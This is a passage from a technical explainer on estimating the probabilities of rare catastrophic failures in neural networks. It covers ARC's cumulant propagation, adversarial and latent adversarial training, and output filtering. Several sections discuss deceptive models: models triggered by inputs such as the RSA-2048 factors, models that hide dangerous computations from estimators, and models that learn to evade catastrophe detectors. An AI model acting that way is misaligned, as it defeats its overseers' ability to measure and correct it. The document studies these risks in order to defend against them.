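The method is weaker on deep networks. The researchers conjecture that its error grows in proportion to $L^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers, whereas the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can even make the estimate worse. The comparison with sampling also counts arithmetic operations rather than running time. In running time, the method often does worse than sampling, because the researchers made little effort to optimise the code.

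The test networks had four hidden layers of width 256. To create rare events, the last layer used a threshold instead of ReLUs, which outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. Cumulant propagation with $K = 3$ took about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With that many runs, naive sampling is of little use for probabilities below about $2 \times 10^{-4}$. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30 per cent at probabilities 100 times lower, near $2 \times 10^{-6}$, where the typical error of naive sampling is about 1,000 per cent.

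Cumulant propagation also beat two methods that sampled the thresholds' inputs and then extrapolated. One fitted a bell curve, much like GLD. The other used sampled means, variances and third cumulants, and did better than the bell curve. So the third cumulant helps, and calculating it from the weights is more accurate than estimating it from samples. Cumulant propagation's advantage lasted down to probabilities of about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, nearly 10,000 times below the limit for naive sampling. For rarer events, no method did much better than always answering zero.

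These results are the best evidence so far that a structural estimate can beat sampling on rare events. But Wu and colleagues did not test importance sampling or multilevel splitting in these experiments, and both would be much stronger competitors than naive sampling.

### What training changes

A random network does nothing useful or dangerous, but every network starts out random. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimate after each step of training. No such method exists yet, and ARC expects finding one to be much harder.

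Low-order cumulants are enough in a wide random network because the higher-order ones are small, but training can make particular high-order cumulants large. Suppose ten features are each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the number of negative features is always even. Any nine of the features are independent, so the pattern doesn't appear in any joint cumulant below the tenth order. A layer of 256 activations has about $4 \times 10^{17}$ distinct tenth-order cumulants, far too many to track.

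The estimator would need "advice" about which few of them matter. ARC suggests collecting this advice during training and updating it with each gradient step. ARC has also considered treating the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, which would amount to compressing them, but it doubts that this works as stated. For example, a network might first scramble its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse, and the useful structure would then be in the scrambled weights.

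The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has begun with a much simpler case, a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights is trained. ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work even there, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. By late 2025 it had made partial progress with a different method that stores information about the network's function as advice. It has since opened a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve the estimates for random networks.

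### Errors that layers have in common

ARC itself considers layer-by-layer modelling fundamentally flawed, partly because each step discards information about how the network computed its activations. For example, let $h$ be a complicated function that outputs 0 or 1 and looks random. A network's first layer computes $h(x)$ and passes it on with $x$. The second layer computes $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the two results agree.

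They always agree, so the network always outputs 1. But if $h$ is too complicated for the estimator to relate to $x$, the estimator treats the first result as a coin flip unrelated to $x$. It then treats the second layer as comparing two independent coin flips, and estimates the probability of outputting 1 as 0.5. The same error could make the estimator underestimate the probability of a catastrophe, if many conditions that look independent all depend on the same hidden computation.

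The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that an estimator could detect that both layers perform the same computation. It could then treat $h(x)$ as a single coin flip and get the right answer, but it would have to model all the layers together. The random networks avoid this problem because each layer has its own independent weights. ARC expects recurrent networks to be much harder because they use the same weights at every step.

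An approximate distribution over all the layers together usually includes combinations of activations that no input could produce, such as the negative ReLU outputs in the Gaussian example. Suppose a later layer checks for a negative ReLU output and triggers a catastrophe if it finds one. The real probability of catastrophe is zero, but the Gaussian estimate for a single ReLU is 25 per cent. Any such estimate could be meaningless for a network that contains many internal consistency checks.

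One could allow only combinations that some input really produces, but the estimate would then be the exact failure rate on some distribution of real inputs. To see why that is too strict, consider a network with $N$ possible inputs. There is an even chance that it never fails and an even chance that it fails on exactly one input, and it is computationally hard to tell which. A reasonable estimate of the failure rate is

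$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot 0 + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{N} = \frac{1}{2N}$$

An estimator limited to real inputs can return a probability above zero only if its distribution includes the input that causes the failure. It usually can't find that input, so it has to return zero, like a search that finds nothing.

The Alignment Research Center suggests tracking statistics, such as averages and covariances, without requiring that a distribution with exactly those values exist. The statistics may contradict one another as long as the estimator has not detected a specific contradiction. Cumulant propagation fits this description because it stores only a list of cumulants. But it works one layer at a time, so it would fail on the network that computes $h(x)$ twice.

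### The difficulty of counting

No efficient method can be accurate for every network, unless a widely held belief in computer science is false. The standard example is a logical formula made of clauses, such as

$$(x_1 \lor \lnot x_3 \lor x_4) \land (\lnot x_2 \lor x_3 \lor \lnot x_5) \land (x_2 \lor \lnot x_4 \lor x_5)$$

Each variable is true or false, and the formula is true if every clause contains at least one true term. Of the 32 possible assignments, 20 make this formula true, a share of 0.625. For long formulas, computer scientists believe that even approximating this share is intractable. A network could cause a catastrophe exactly when its input makes such a formula true, so estimating its failure rate would be just as hard.

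One can still make reasonable guesses. A clause with three different variables is true with probability 7/8. If we treat the three clauses as independent, we estimate that all of them are true with probability $(7/8)^3 \approx 0.67$, close to the correct 0.625. The guess is too high because no two clauses in this formula can be false at once.

Looking at the structure can correct much larger errors. Suppose 20 clauses all contain $x_1$ and otherwise have no variables in common. Independence gives $(7/8)^{20} = 0.07$. But $x_1$ is true half the time, which makes every clause true, so the real answer is

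$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^{20} \approx 0.50$$

ARC replies to the hardness argument that the estimate needs to use only the information that went into choosing the formula. The independent guess is exactly right on average over randomly chosen formulas, but it would be badly wrong if training selected the formula because many inputs satisfy it. Training is an efficient process, though, and the information it used to select the formula was available at the time. An estimator that ran alongside training could start by assuming the network is random and revise its estimate whenever training made a choice that wasn't random.

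This reply depends on the idea of knowing as much as the training process or the model does, and it is unclear what that means. It could mean knowing the regularities that training built into the weights, but nobody has given a precise way to decide which regularities count. It could also mean knowing the model's own belief, such as the probability that a scheming model assigns to getting a good opportunity to act. But the model forms that belief while planning, on a particular input. Extracting it is the older problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, getting a model to reveal what it knows when it may be disposed to hide it, and carrying distributions through layers does not obviously help with that.

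### A trigger that testers cannot produce

A deceptive model could also misbehave only on one particular input, such as a factor of RSA-2048 in Hubinger's example. Each factor is 1,024 bits long, so a random string of that length has a probability of about $10^{-308}$ of being one of them. An estimator that was perfectly accurate for random strings would therefore estimate the risk as practically zero.

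The problem here is the input distribution. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that widening the distribution will not detect every case of this kind. It hopes to predict future inputs as well as the model can. If the model can predict that someone will publish the factors, the estimate should include that prediction. There is no worked-out method for this, and it again requires extracting knowledge encoded in the model.

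### Can it work for real models?

Even a perfect analysis of a network's weights might not reveal its failure rate, because the rate also depends on how properties of users' requests are correlated. Suppose analysis shows that a model fails when a request is extremely long, abusive and full of false claims. If each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled requests, assuming independence gives a failure rate of $8 \times 10^{-12}$. But if the same angry users tend to write requests with all three properties, the rate could be as high as $2 \times 10^{-4}$, or 25 million times higher.

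Under ARC's standard, an estimate only has to reflect what the model has learned, so this error is acceptable if the model hasn't learned the correlation either, which may be the case. That standard is reasonable for catching deliberate deception, but it makes the method much less useful for forecasting accidental failures, since a model is unlikely to have learned how often users will trigger its faults.

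The behaviours are also far more complicated than a threshold on one number. Suppose the prompt is ten random dictionary words, and the event is that ChatGPT writes at least 100 words and ends with a threat to kill the user. A reply could reach that ending through an enormous number of unlikely stories. A structural method would have to add up their probabilities from the weights without generating the stories, and nobody has shown how to do that. If ChatGPT can search the web, the probability also depends on which pages it finds. Importance sampling might give a usable figure, since it needs only a proposal distribution that often produces such endings.

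There is little experimental evidence that this goal can be met. Even the simpler activation methods have had mixed results on trained transformers, and structural estimates have clearly succeeded only on random networks. That success weakens the objection that they can never beat sampling, but it is weak evidence that they would work on a network in which training has created complicated dependencies.

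Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, sets out the programme's two main bets in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising computation they have studied. The second, riskier bet is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he gives a less than even chance. He says that at present the only way to learn how often GPT-5.6 solves a simple kind of maths problem is to run it and count. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

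## Using an estimate as a training signal

A developer who can estimate a failure probability can try to train the model to lower the estimate. Wu and Hilton suggest gradient descent, which requires an estimate that changes smoothly with the model's weights. *Low probability estimation*, a critique of ARC's programme by a former ARC researcher, points out that the estimate needn't be an accurate probability, because the developer can treat it simply as a number to reduce.

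### The gradient of a failure probability

Take a single prompt and a model $p_\theta$ that samples its reply $y$, and let $C(y) = 1$ if the reply is a failure. The failure probability is $P = \sum_y C(y)\,p_\theta(y)$. Since $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \ln p_\theta$, its gradient is

$$\nabla P = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[C(y)\,\nabla \ln p_\theta(y)\right]$$

Only failures contribute to this average, and naive sampling rarely produces one. Drawing replies from a proposal distribution $r$ and reweighting them gives

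$$\nabla P = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim r}\left[\frac{p_\theta(y)}{r(y)}\,C(y)\,\nabla \ln p_\theta(y)\right]$$

Both expressions equal the same gradient, so a better proposal makes the estimate less noisy but can't make the gradient larger. For a one-token reply with failure probability $P = 10^{-6}$, the derivative of $P$ with respect to the bad token's logit is $P(1-P)$, or about $10^{-6}$.

| | Naive sampling | Proposal that fails half the time |
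|---|---|---|
| Slope estimate from a failure | about 1 | about 0.000002 |
| Share of samples that are failures | one in a million | one in two |
| Average slope | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Samples for a 10 per cent error | 100 million | 100 |

Minimising the logarithm of the probability keeps the gradient from shrinking with $P$, because $\nabla \ln P = \nabla P / P$. The slope is now $1-P$, or almost 1. With the other tokens' logits fixed and a learning rate of 1, lowering the probability from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-9}$ would take about 7 updates, compared with 999 million when minimising $P$ itself.

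In practice, the developer can estimate the numerator and the denominator from the same samples, with weights $w_i = p_\theta(y_i)/r(y_i)$:

$$\nabla \ln P \approx \frac{\sum_i w_i\,C(y_i)\,\nabla \ln p_\theta(y_i)}{\sum_i w_i\,C(y_i)}$$

An error that multiplies every weight by the same factor cancels out of the fraction. But if none of the samples is a failure, the fraction is zero divided by zero, so using the logarithm still requires finding failures.

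The logarithm also rewards reductions in $P$ however small $P$ already is. Reducing $P$ from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-13}$ improves the objective as much as reducing it from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-4}$. A developer with a target of $\varepsilon$ could minimise $\ln(P + \varepsilon)$ instead. Its gradient, $\nabla P/(P+\varepsilon)$, is close to that of $\ln P$ while $P$ is far above the target and fades once $P$ is below it.

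With many prompts, it matters whether the developer takes the logarithm before or after averaging. Suppose the model fails on one prompt with probability 0.1 and another with probability $10^{-6}$. If the developer minimises the logarithm of the average, nearly all of the gradient comes from the first prompt. Averaging the logarithms gives both prompts equal weight, although the first causes 100,000 times as many failures.

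### Models that always pick the top token

At temperature 0, the model either fails on a given input or doesn't, and a tiny change in the weights almost never affects the outcome. The number of failures in a sample therefore has zero gradient with respect to the weights almost everywhere.

Suppose the input $x$ follows a standard normal distribution and the model fails when $x$ exceeds a weight $\theta$. At $\theta = 4.75$, the failure rate is about $10^{-6}$ and its slope with respect to $\theta$ is about $-5 \times 10^{-6}$. But each sampled input contributes 0 or 1 to the count, with a slope of zero, so, as Wu explains, averaging the samples' slopes doesn't give the slope of the failure rate. The problem is worse with text because there are only finitely many inputs of a given length, so even the exact failure rate changes in jumps.

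A smooth estimate avoids this. GLD fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit. Its estimate depends only on the mean and standard deviation of the gaps, which change gradually with the weights. In the earlier example, with a mean of $-12$ and a standard deviation of 2, the estimate was about $10^{-9}$. Lowering the mean by 0.1 reduces it by 27 per cent, so training would have a useful gradient even if no sampled input came close to failing.

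QLD is less convenient because it counts how many recombined activations produce the target token, and this count also changes in jumps. A developer would have to smooth it before training on it. Wu tried replacing one of the two parts with a bell curve, which would make the estimate smooth, but this version was less accurate than ordinary QLD.

### The link with adversarial training

Suppose the developer estimates the failure rate by drawing inputs $x_i$ from a proposal. At temperatures above 0, the gradient of the estimate is

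$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\nabla q_\theta(x_i)$$

where $q_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's failure probability on input $x_i$. Inputs on which the model almost never fails contribute almost nothing. To lower the estimate, the developer must therefore search for inputs that cause failures and train the model to behave better on them, which is adversarial training with a weight on each example. At temperature 0, the developer would have to use the failing inputs with an ordinary training loss, because the count itself has no gradient.

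Wu and Hilton conclude that training on an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, so it also depends on finding failures. They note that protection against failures found by one search method generally transfers poorly to failures found by others.

The gradient of an activation-based estimate can come entirely from ordinary inputs, without any search for bad ones, through changes in the activations that would make a failure more or less likely. The same would be true of a mechanistic estimate, which can be smooth because it carries a distribution through the network instead of counting outcomes. This possibility is a large part of why the Alignment Research Center prefers these methods to importance sampling.

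### Experiments with small classifiers

Wu's thesis tested whether training on a structural estimate can work in practice, using methods Wu calls *Deduction-Projection Estimators* (DPEs). Like ARC's layer-by-layer method, DPEs carry a simplified distribution through the network. Wu used them to raise a classifier's accuracy, which poses the same difficulty as lowering a failure rate, because counting correct answers or failures gives no gradient.

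The task was to output the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 0.2, 1.5, −0.5, 0.8, the answer is 4. The numbers came from a standard normal distribution. The networks were recurrent, meaning they read one number at a time and updated a small set of hidden values. All had fewer than 100 weights, too few to solve the task perfectly.

For each size, Wu trained five networks with cross-entropy, the usual loss $-\ln p(\text{correct answer})$, and kept the most accurate. Wu then used that network as the starting point for training on other objectives. Wu also checked two networks and found that further training with cross-entropy barely changed their accuracy, so extra training time alone doesn't explain the gains.

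For lists of three numbers, Wu could calculate the exact accuracy. Each hidden unit is either on or off, which divides the possible inputs into regions where the network is linear, and a formula from spherical geometry gives the size of each region. Training on this exact value raised one network's accuracy from 83.8 to 85.4 per cent. But the training was unstable, and accuracy later fell to 83.1 per cent before slowly recovering.

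Longer lists required an approximation called Gaussian Mixture Half-space Pruning (GMHP). It represents the inputs as a mixture of bell curves and splits each curve in two at every hidden unit, with one part for when the unit is on and one for when it is off. It keeps only the 10,000 most probable parts so that the number stays manageable.

Wu compared GMHP with a simpler objective that smooths the ordinary count of errors. If $m$ is the correct answer's logit minus the highest other logit, this objective averages

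$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{m/\delta}}$$

over samples, with $\delta = 0.01$. The table shows five of the 16 network sizes.

| Numbers in list | Hidden units | Accuracy with cross-entropy | Change with GMHP (points) | Change with smoothed count (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 43.3% | +2.0 | +0.7 |
| 4 | 6 | 86.5% | −0.7 | +0.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 42.8% | +3.3 | +4.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 54.2% | −3.1 | +0.2 |
| 8 | 6 | 40.5% | +0.2 | +1.6 |

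Over all 16 sizes, GMHP beat cross-entropy 11 times, with an average gain of 0.5 percentage points. The smoothed count beat cross-entropy 14 times, with an average gain of 1.6 points. GMHP beat the smoothed count at only three sizes. The experiments show that gradient descent on a structural estimate can improve a network, but smoothing ordinary samples usually worked better in them.

That advantage might not carry over to rare failures. The smoothed count gets nearly all its gradient from inputs where the top two logits are almost tied, and these inputs were common in Wu's task. If the gap between a catastrophic reply and the top reply is 12 on every sampled input, the smoothed count has almost no gradient either. GMHP could also miss rare failures, because it discards the least probable parts of the distribution, which may contain them.

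The method also needs a simple rule for the correct answer and an exact description of the input distribution. For real data, Wu suggests using a generative model as the input distribution, so that the estimate at least refers to a distribution that a computer can define. Nobody has shown that this works for a task such as recognising cats, let alone for conversation.

### Language models trained this way

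As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an example of training a language model to lower an activation-based or mechanistic estimate of its own failure rate. The closest method is RePULSe, in which Zhao and colleagues train a second model to write bad replies and then train the main model to give those replies lower probability.

RePULSe never calculates a failure probability, but its extra update has the form of a log-probability gradient. It samples replies in proportion to $p_\theta(y)\,e^{-\beta R(y)}$, where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly to favour low rewards. The average of $\nabla \ln p_\theta$ over these replies is exactly

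$$\nabla \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[e^{-\beta R(y)}\right]$$

For large $\beta$, the worst replies dominate this expectation, so it acts as a smooth substitute for the failure probability. The method still depends on sampling bad replies, as importance sampling and adversarial training do.

Other recent work offers estimates for evaluation rather than training. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for replies that consume excessive computing resources. Their method concentrates on increasingly severe replies and needs as few as 200 evaluations. They suggest that developers use the results to decide where alignment work is most needed, which doesn't require the estimate to have a gradient.

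### Lowering the estimate without lowering the risk

Training might lower an estimate by making its assumptions false. The critique in *Low probability estimation* calls this "dangerous Goodharting", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.

Suppose a model fails when two internal features, $A$ and $B$, are both active. Each is active on one input in 1,000. If they are independent, the failure rate is $10^{-6}$, and an estimator that multiplies the two frequencies gets it right. Training then minimises

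$$\ln \Pr(A) + \ln \Pr(B)$$

Of the inputs that activate $A$, only one in 1,000 also activates $B$. If each input contributes about equally to the gradient, 99.9 per cent of the gradient comes from inputs on which the model doesn't fail. Training could switch both features off on those inputs and leave them on where they cause failures. Each would then be active on one input in a million, and the estimate would fall to $10^{-12}$ while the failure rate stayed at $10^{-6}$.

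This outcome isn't inevitable. If the network uses the same weights to activate $A$ on both harmless and dangerous inputs, training on the harmless ones should reduce the failures too. But the estimator has the same weakness as the expected loss here, because the rare inputs that matter contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

GLD would be even easier to defeat. In the example with a mean gap of $-12$, reducing the standard deviation from 2 to 1.9 lowers the estimate about sevenfold. Training could do this by making the model's logits vary slightly less across ordinary inputs, without changing its response to a trigger that occurs once in a million inputs and is probably missing from the sample.

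Wu saw a mild version of this problem. When GMHP kept fewer parts of the distribution, it became a worse guide to accuracy, which Wu attributes to training improving the large regions at the expense of the small ones. These networks had no hidden goals, but a deceptive model that understood the estimator could also try to keep its dangerous computations where the estimator wouldn't detect them.

A developer can check for such problems with a second estimator that is not used in training, such as importance sampling with a new proposal. This check weakens if the developer keeps changing the training method until the model passes, because the second estimator then influences training too.

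### Bias and noise

Some errors matter less for training than for measurement. If an estimator is always 500 times too high, the logarithm of its estimate is too high by a constant, which doesn't affect the gradient. GMHP underestimated accuracy by many percentage points, but for one network its estimates rose and fell almost in step with the true accuracy. QLD's overestimates in the tests by Parulekar and Liu would also be harmless for training if they were always too high by the same factor, but training changes the activations, so it may change that factor too.

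Random noise mostly averages out over many small steps, but a proposal that consistently misses one kind of failure causes a lasting error. In the earlier example of a model that can fail in two equally likely ways, training could eliminate the one the proposal finds. The estimate would then fall to zero while half of the original risk remained.

Zhao and colleagues try to avoid this by training their second model to cover as many kinds of bad reply as possible, even if it also writes some less useful ones. They also update it as the main model changes. In limited tests, targets based only on the original model worked worse, which suggests that a second model that isn't updated would gradually become less useful.

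At 500 replies per request, each update of the estimate would take 156,500 replies for all 313 requests used by Angell and colleagues. A developer could use fewer requests per step and accept more noise, but each step would still take much more computation than an ordinary training update.

### Detector errors and ordinary performance

Training on an estimate can also exploit the catastrophe detector. If the detector recognises a fixed share $s$ of all catastrophes, the estimated probability is $sP$, and

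$$\nabla \ln(sP) = \nabla \ln P$$

In principle, even a detector that catches one catastrophe in a million could therefore provide the right gradient. But $s$ depends on what the model writes, so training can reduce $sP$ by making catastrophes harder for the detector to recognise or by replacing them with kinds it never recognises.

False alarms also distort the gradient. If they far outnumber real failures, training mostly changes the style of harmless replies that look suspicious.

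A developer must also keep the model useful, for instance by minimising

$$L + \lambda \ln P$$

where $L$ is the expected loss and $\lambda$ sets the importance of safety. With $\lambda = 0.01$, reducing the failure probability tenfold is worth an increase of 0.023 in the expected loss, whether the probability starts at $10^{-3}$ or $10^{-9}$. A small $\lambda$ limits the cost to ordinary performance but may leave the failure rate too high.

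There is little evidence on how much training on such an estimate harms a model's ordinary performance. RePULSe lost almost no average reward in its two-token test. In Wu's experiments, training for exact accuracy produced more correct answers but worsened the cross-entropy loss, so the network's probabilities became less reliable. We can't infer much from either result about a large assistant that has to avoid catastrophes in every subject it discusses.

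### Attacking with distributions or activations

Ordinary adversarial training requires the attacker to find an actual input that causes a failure. In relaxed adversarial training, which Hubinger proposed in 2019, the attacker only has to describe a kind of input, such as a text that contains the factors of RSA-2048. An overseer then judges how the model would behave if it received such an input.

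A low-probability estimator could take over part of the overseer's role. The attacker would propose input distributions with a high estimated failure rate, and the developer would train the model to lower the estimate on each. *Low probability estimation* calls the general idea promising and recommends experiments with far simpler tools than those ARC hopes to build. But it expresses doubt that attackers could construct suitable distributions. They would have to describe a large set of realistic inputs and predict that the model might fail on at least one, without being able to identify any input that causes a failure.

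The RSA example remains difficult even with the logarithm, because a random string has about a $10^{-308}$ chance of being one of the factors. If the model's other failures have a total probability of $10^{-15}$, the factors contribute about one part in $10^{293}$ of the gradient. Training would have no noticeable effect on the RSA failure unless the attacker could define a distribution in which the correct factors were common.

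*Latent adversarial training* searches for harmful changes to the model's activations instead of its inputs. If $h(x)$ is an activation on an ordinary input and $f_\theta$ is the rest of the network, the developer minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\bigl(f_\theta(h(x) + \delta)\bigr)\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the activation, $\varepsilon$ limits its size, and $\ell$ is high when the output is harmful. At each step, the developer finds the change that increases $\ell$ the most and trains the network to behave well despite it. For the RSA model, the search could in principle activate the feature that means "these are the correct factors" without anyone knowing the factors.

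Wu and Hilton therefore expect that latent adversarial training can work when finding a bad input is too hard. They cite Sheshadri and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that this training made language models more robust to persistent harmful behaviours.

The Alignment Research Center compares latent adversarial training to sampling from a simple model of the activations: the real activations plus Gaussian noise. But latent adversarial training searches only for the worst point within a fixed distance of the real activations. Suppose a failure requires moving an activation five standard deviations in one direction. Gaussian noise would do this with a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-7}$. A search limited to three standard deviations would never reach the failure, while one limited to six would find it, and the model would then train on it at full strength.

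Latent adversarial training thus avoids the factor $P$ in the gradient, but it doesn't estimate how likely a failure is. It may also train the network against activations that no text could produce, a problem it shares with activation-based estimates. Defending against these activations could use capacity that the model needs for ordinary tasks.

### Why not filter the outputs?

A developer with a good detector could run it on every reply and block the ones it flags. If the detector catches 99 per cent of catastrophic replies, blocking reduces their rate a hundredfold immediately. The developer needs no estimator, and the model's weights don't change.

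ARC's first answer is that a careful detector may cost too much to run on every reply. At a cent per reply, checking a billion replies daily would cost \$10 million a day. This argument is weaker if a cheap first check can select the suspicious replies. If it passes one reply in 1,000 to the expensive detector, the detector's cost falls to \$10,000 a day, but any catastrophic reply that the first check misses gets through.

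ARC's second reply is that blocking an action can itself be catastrophic when there is no safe alternative. An AI system controlling a dangerous industrial process may have to act within seconds, and stopping it halfway could cause the accident the filter is supposed to prevent. In such cases, the developer needs a model that is very unlikely to propose a catastrophic action.

Training may also have an advantage over filtering when the detector is weak. A filter that recognises one catastrophe in a million lets almost all of them through. Training against the same detector could also make the undetected catastrophes rarer, provided they have the same causes inside the model as the detected ones and the model doesn't learn to evade the detector.
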